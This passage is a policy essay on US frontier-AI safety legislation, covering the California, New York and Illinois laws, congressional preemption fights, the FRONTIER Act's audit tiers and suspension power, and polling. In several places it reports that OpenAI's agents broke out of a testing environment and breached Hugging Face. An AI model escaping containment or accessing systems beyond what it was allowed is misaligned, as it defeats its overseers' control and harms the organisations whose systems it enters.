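Hochul's changes cut the largest penalties by 90%, and a company no longer has to show that its safeguards were adequate by an outside standard. But the changes also widened the definition of a disaster, and New York has its own supervisory office and a shorter deadline for incident reports than California.

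Hochul presented the law as building on California's, so that two leading technology states would share a standard while the federal government lagged behind. This argument about compliance costs addresses companies' complaints about conflicting state laws, and it works equally well on people whether or not they worry about catastrophe.

### Illinois adds the audit

Illinois went the other way. SB 315 requires the yearly outside audit that SB 53 had left out.

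State Senator Mary Edly-Allen argued for acting before a catastrophe, and Governor JB Pritzker remarked on costs falling on ordinary people, but both were talking about the law as a whole. The best argument for the audit itself came from critics of SB 53 who had complained that the state could not verify compliance. Legislators delayed the audits until 2028, which partly answered the objection that nobody was equipped to do them.

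The Illinois audit is also less strict than the one in SB 1047. The June 2024 version of that bill barred a developer without a certificate from releasing its model. In Illinois the auditor reports on whether the company has complied, and a bad report does not block a release.

OpenAI wants the shared template to become a national standard, so it may support the Illinois bill more because it prefers one set of rules to several than because it thinks a catastrophe is likely.

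Illinois might have accepted a heavier duty because previews of a new Anthropic model raised fears of faster cyberattacks in spring 2026, while the bill was pending. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot explain the decision, because it happened later in July, after Pritzker signed the law on July 6.

### Why people who accept the risk oppose the bills

Salib, who is skeptical of AI regulation in general, was puzzled by writers who agree that AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people and that laws should address this, but who oppose each such law when it is about to pass. His examples were Kevin Frazier, who had written against the RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticized SB 1047 and called for federal law to override all state regulation of AI.

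Frazier thought that RAISE's penalties might be too small for large companies and too big for small ones, and that the attorney general would lack the resources to enforce the act well. He also thought that words such as "appropriate" were ambiguous and that there might be too few independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had made mostly similar objections to SB 1047. Salib does not dispute these points but says they would count against almost any law, because every law contains some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget.

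According to Salib, the three writers answer that they do want a law, but a federal one. Ball and Rozenshtein add that one state's view of the right trade-off between risk and progress "may not be representative of the country as a whole." This is a serious fairness concern, since California's rules bind companies that serve everyone. Salib replies that people should reject a state bill in favor of a federal one only if they can describe the better law and have reason to think Congress will offer it, and in June 2025 he saw no sign of that.

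To apply his test, suppose a better bill would prevent one and a half times as much harm as the current bill, but passing the current bill would rule out the better one. Holding out makes sense only if the better bill has more than a two-thirds chance of passing, and the chance must be higher still if a disaster could happen during the wait. If legislators can pass the current bill now and improve it later, they have no reason to hold out.

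Salib's argument works best against objections to how the bill was drafted. It is weaker against someone who thinks the bill would barely reduce the risk or would increase it. People who accept the danger can consistently agree with Lofgren and Eshoo, who preferred controls on the physical tools for making weapons.

His predictions have proved partly right. He expected states to copy one another's laws instead of writing incompatible ones, and New York and Illinois largely did. Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by December 2026. He also expected that if bills like SB 1047 failed, a worse law or none would probably follow. California got SB 53, and whether it is worse depends on what one wanted from the law. It does much less to make developers answerable for unreasonable risks, but it offers a cheap way to learn more, after a delay of one year. Newsom comes closer to passing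 Salib's test than the writers do, because he rejected a bill, commissioned a study and then signed a replacement.

### Catastrophe in other states' AI reports

Few states have even rejected a bill on catastrophic risk. Many have instead asked a committee to study AI, and those committees have paid little attention to catastrophic risk. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) searched all 50 states for committees set up by a legislature or governor. It found them in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report.

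The researchers scored how deeply each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, such as health, education and government services. The reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks. The researchers then noted every risk a report mentioned, however briefly, and compared these risks with the AI Risk Repository, a catalog drawn from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
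|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| AI working worse for some groups than others | 17% | 50% |

None of the 18 reports mentioned the danger that an AI might pursue its own goals, which is close to "loss of control" as the frontier laws use the term. The paper gives 13% for weapons and mass harm in its text but 16% in its table. The table's figure fits better, since three of 18 reports is about 17%.

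One explanation is that committees mostly study the uses of AI that their own agencies and residents are likely to meet. Another is who advises them. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison is uneven, since the research documents were chosen for the catalog because they classify risks, while a state report may have had other purposes.

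The study has little information on the three states that passed frontier laws. Its California report is a 2023 paper on generative AI, not the 2025 report that shaped SB 53. New York is not in the sample, and the Illinois report dates from 2024. Still, the findings suggest these three states are unusual. Experts in other states probably never discussed loss of control in their reports, so a sponsor there might defend a bill better by arguing that companies should keep their promises.

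### Evidence, burden and coalition

The burden on developers changed most between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the least expensive kind the bill covered. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million regardless of the model's cost and, unlike SB 1047, does not hold developers responsible for how dangerous their models are.

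The coalition changed after the burden did:

| | On SB 1047 in 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Vetoed it | Signed SB 53 |
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported SB 53 |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Supported SB 315 |
| CalChamber | Opposed it | Opposed SB 53 unless amended |
| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed it | Helped lead the working group behind SB 53 |

Most opponents of SB 1047 later accepted a bill without its duties. If better evidence had persuaded them, some should have come to accept the duties themselves. Illinois is the exception, because it added a duty and OpenAI supported the bill anyway. By then OpenAI had to comply with two similar state laws and had an interest in keeping a third consistent with them, so the wider coalition probably explains more in Illinois than the size of the burden does.

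The breach at Hugging Face, the most striking evidence, came after all three governors had signed. The laws therefore do not show that legislators, or the companies that dropped their opposition, think a catastrophe is more likely than they did in 2024. California's next debate will be a better test because legislators will know about the breach when they vote. They will be considering the standards, independent testing and shutdown powers that Newsom's agencies recommended in November 2026, which would impose a heavier burden than SB 1047 would have.

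## How the arguments fared in Congress

In Congress, the argument began over the added cost of following different rules in different states. The technology industry wanted a federal law that would override state laws, known as preemption, and the first proposal included no federal safety rules in exchange.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, forced a vote on removing it, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

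The margin of the Senate vote on the moratorium is poor evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic risk, because the moratorium covered state AI laws of every kind. A senator could vote against it to save a rule on deepfakes or child safety. Marsha Blackburn herself was willing to override the states on catastrophic risk if federal duties replaced state ones. A summary from her office describes a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to write protocols for managing catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The same section would preempt state laws on the subject.

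President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome would also lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The courts have not settled the matter. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced it with a lighter law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

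The industry's evidence of a patchwork of state AI laws is mostly a count of bills. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) found 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only two states enacted frontier safety laws that year, and those laws are now very similar. The count is a fair argument for harmonizing state AI law in general, but it shows very little about the cost of laws aimed at catastrophic risk.

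A dispute in Utah suggests that the administration objected to more than conflicting state rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state House, proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue as California's SB 53 and the same 15 days for reporting incidents. HB 286 added child protection plans for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue, but a company that already complied with SB 53 would have found much of it familiar. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

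### The trade in the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models but let them keep regulating how people use AI. In return, federal law would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and give licensed outside auditors access to their records, staff and systems every six months. Companies could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

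The sponsors justified the trade with political and administrative reasons rather than an estimate of the risk. In a joint op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they said that AI policy would last only if it was "written by both parties". *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, argues that state attorneys general should help enforce the federal rules so that protection does not depend on the federal government alone. It also says that the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

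The draft would also have cost taxpayers more than any of the state laws appears to. It authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models and then had $15 million. If 15 developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance, as in the earlier rough estimate for a law like SB 53, compliance and the center's funding would together cost $175 million a year. A law that cut the risk of a $100 billion disaster by 10% would then break even if the disaster's annual probability were 1.75%. This calculation omits the cost of the audits, but it also counts the center's whole budget as spending to prevent catastrophe, even though the center does other work.

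Both halves of the trade would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office said the expiry of preemption would force Congress to stay engaged as the technology changed. Expiry is also a concession to people who doubt the risk, because the duties would lapse unless somebody made the case for them again. Three years may be too short to gather the evidence. In the earlier worked example, each year of reporting has a 20% chance of revealing a high risk, so three years give only a 49% chance.

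Safety groups disliked the trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but did not think it offered enough to justify displacing state laws. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would "weaponize" the preemption clause in court to get other state measures struck down.

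Their objection is strongest on subjects such as child safety, where states have passed laws and Congress mostly has not, and weaker on catastrophe. Fiefia signed the letter, but he said at a panel in December that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His complaint there was that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and that a state that could not legislate for that long might miss a risk nobody had foreseen.

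### Tiers and audits in the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors reworked the safety provisions over seven weeks of feedback and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. In July they introduced the result as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

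| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
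| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Pay a licensed organization to assess continuously whether the safeguards are good enough |

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, defended the tiers as a way to spare startups "unnecessary federal red tape" (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Counting what a company spends on AI also narrows a gap in the state laws. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and $40 million a year in sales avoids the heavier state duties, but it would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act because its sales over three years total $120 million. A laboratory with no sales would still avoid the heavier duties.

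The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. Yet it also requires them to consider advances in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds because they let companies build dangerous models with less computation. Allowing only increases protects smaller companies from a regulator who wants to extend the rules, but it leaves Congress to deal with any dangerous model that falls below the thresholds.

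The federal bill would require more information than California does in one respect. It defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach.

The dispute about probability would surface in the top tier's assessments. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The bill defines them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year to its users and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. An assessor who puts the yearly chance of that disaster at one in a thousand would find that the risk cancels the benefit, while one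 who puts it at one in a million would find the benefit a thousand times greater than the risk.

Under the bill, each applicant for a license would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which officials would approve or reject. Congress would therefore leave the choice of a probability to licensed assessors. Assessors would have a reason to be cautious, because they could lose their license if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had flagged the problem and the developer had not fixed it. But the developer would pay the assessor, and the bill shields assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on whether assessors were independent.

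The June draft of the bill had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill dropped it. ARI criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The bill's preemption clause would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws already passed, such as those of California, New York and Illinois, despite the word "new". A supporter quoted in Capitol Releases wanted the state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. The timing matters because developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks.

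### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

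Anthropic's draft bill would instead require a judge's approval first. The FRONTIER Act's order is faster, but it exposes companies for up to 45 days to an official who is wrong or hostile. Someone should prefer Anthropic's version if they fear abuse more than a fast-moving disaster, and the FRONTIER Act's if they fear it less.

Both set the threshold roughly where SB 53 does, at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A numerical threshold lets a judge check whether the harm an official claims is large enough. But this one is high. If AI agents were breaking into companies and doing $50 million in damage, an official could suspend the model only by showing that much worse harm might soon follow.

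The line also leaves much to the secretary's judgment, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" without saying how likely the harm must be. Secretaries could therefore reach opposite findings about the same model, depending on how likely they already think catastrophe is. The bill also might not prevent a repeat of June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to halt two models. It makes the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, but they could still restrict it on other grounds.

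### The incidents and the calls for a slower pace

The Hugging Face breach became public the week the sponsors introduced the bill, too late to explain why they wrote it, but it gave them a new argument. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Houchin used the breach to argue for compulsory reporting, which it supports well. It would have been a much weaker argument for the suspension power, because OpenAI's agents did far less damage than the bill requires for a suspension.

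Other sponsors spoke mostly of urgency. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "only the first step". His second remark supports opponents' suspicion that people who back light rules already intend heavier ones. According to a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Congress had to act "before the next major incident".

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting until the harm was documented (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The comparison is a fair warning about how slowly Congress moves, but it does not show that an AI catastrophe is likely, since social media did its harm gradually and visibly. In September Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the speaker of the House to cancel a recess and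 vote on AI safeguards.

By then some developers were asking for restraint themselves. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the wider industry began to discuss how fast AI should advance. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that many AI leaders said governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI, though it was unclear how much oversight they would accept.

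One possible reason for an industry to ask for its own regulation is that, until November, it could get state laws preempted only by accepting federal rules. A company that expected stricter state laws could want a federal law just to preempt them, so its support for one is weak evidence that it fears a catastrophe. Asking everybody to slow down is somewhat better evidence, because a slower pace would reduce the leading companies' sales, although it would also make catching up harder for rivals.

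President Trump was not persuaded. In mid-September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. AP describes him as resisting anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. Late that month he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia that relied on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors to assess safety. He called this kind of arrangement "self-policing". The accord includes outside audits, which the FRONTIER Act would require, so he seems to disagree with the bill's sponsors more about compulsion than about whether audits are useful.

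Liccardo said the objection he heard most was competition with China. This objection has some force against a rule that delays American models, such as a suspension or a long pause, because Chinese developers would not have to wait. It has much less force against requirements to publish a framework or report an incident. In response, Liccardo planned a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests, which could make it easier for both countries to be cautious if China took part.

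### Where the talks stalled

None of this produced a law before the midterm elections. On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed. The next day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying.

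The House was not much faster. Eleven bills containing most of the rest of the Great American AI Act cleared the Science Committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

In early December, lawmakers in the two chambers still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones, and they had not decided whether to create a Senate committee for AI. Committee leaders have a reason to resist a faster route for legislation on a subject if they would lose control of it. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI.

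Light duties drew more agreement. Liccardo said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. The talks therefore stalled more over what companies would get in return for accepting these duties than over the duties themselves.

### The November rewrite and the prospect of a veto

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that replaced the original preemption clause with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws but states could keep or pass stronger ones. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, which California's advisers had proposed letting the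 state cap. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

A federal floor would address the safety groups' concerns but undo the trade, because companies would still have to meet any stricter state standard. They would be protected only from state laws too weak to affect them. A floor would also lead to disputes over which law is stronger. For example, a state law could be stricter than the federal one in requiring incident reports within a day but looser in letting companies redact more of them.

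Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said in December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that industry wanted one consistent national approach. His example of conflicting rules came from online child safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. That conflict is real, but the frontier laws contain nothing like it. Butler, on the same panel, thought Congress could get most of the uniformity by matching the strongest state protections, because states would then have little reason to add their own. This would give companies a single standard but make compliance more expensive.

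Democrats will not be able to pass a bill alone. Even if all their senators vote together, they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain for this reason. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so a member will have to reintroduce it.

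Some Republicans might side with Democrats. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, helps lead. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats could tie their proposals to the White House's March framework, which asked Congress to protect children and prevent surges in electricity costs, among other things. The aims AP lists do not include preventing catastrophe. Trump would be more likely to sign a bill built on that framework, but its safety requirements would depend on what Democrats could add.

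At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, and a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in early December to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a halt would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation. Governments usually study a danger before deciding whether to stop it. A halt would reverse that order, and the whole country would bear the burden of delay before anyone knew what the legislation would achieve.

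### What the polls measured

Members of Congress also have to judge what voters would accept. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring, and voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

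Neither result measures support for a law to prevent catastrophe, since people can worry about AI for many other reasons. The two statements also don't mention a cost, and people agree more readily to caution when it appears to be free.

In an older poll, from spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) reported that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That is strong support for accepting some delay. But "more slowly" is vague, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a medicine arriving two years late or higher bills. The question also combined safety with data security, so this poll, too, cannot show how many people would accept such losses to prevent a catastrophe.

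### Whether talk of extinction helps

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors avoided the word "extinction" when they introduced it, and spoke instead of catastrophic risk, clear rules and American leadership. Supporters of bans and pauses used stronger language. Sanders called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the companies' plans to Russian roulette. The FRONTIER Act was also the milder proposal, so nobody can tell from these cases whether wording or substance mattered more in winning support.

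Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three online experiments for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others described its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which is evidence against the complaint that one concern crowds out the other. In all three experiments, though, people were much more concerned about present harms to begin with.

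The experiments measured worry among members of the public. They did not measure willingness to pay for a rule, and they did not study legislators. A sponsor can conclude that mentioning extinction probably won't make voters forget about fraud or bias. But the experiments did not test whether it would win over a colleague who doubts the risk or convince that colleague that the sponsor is exaggerating.
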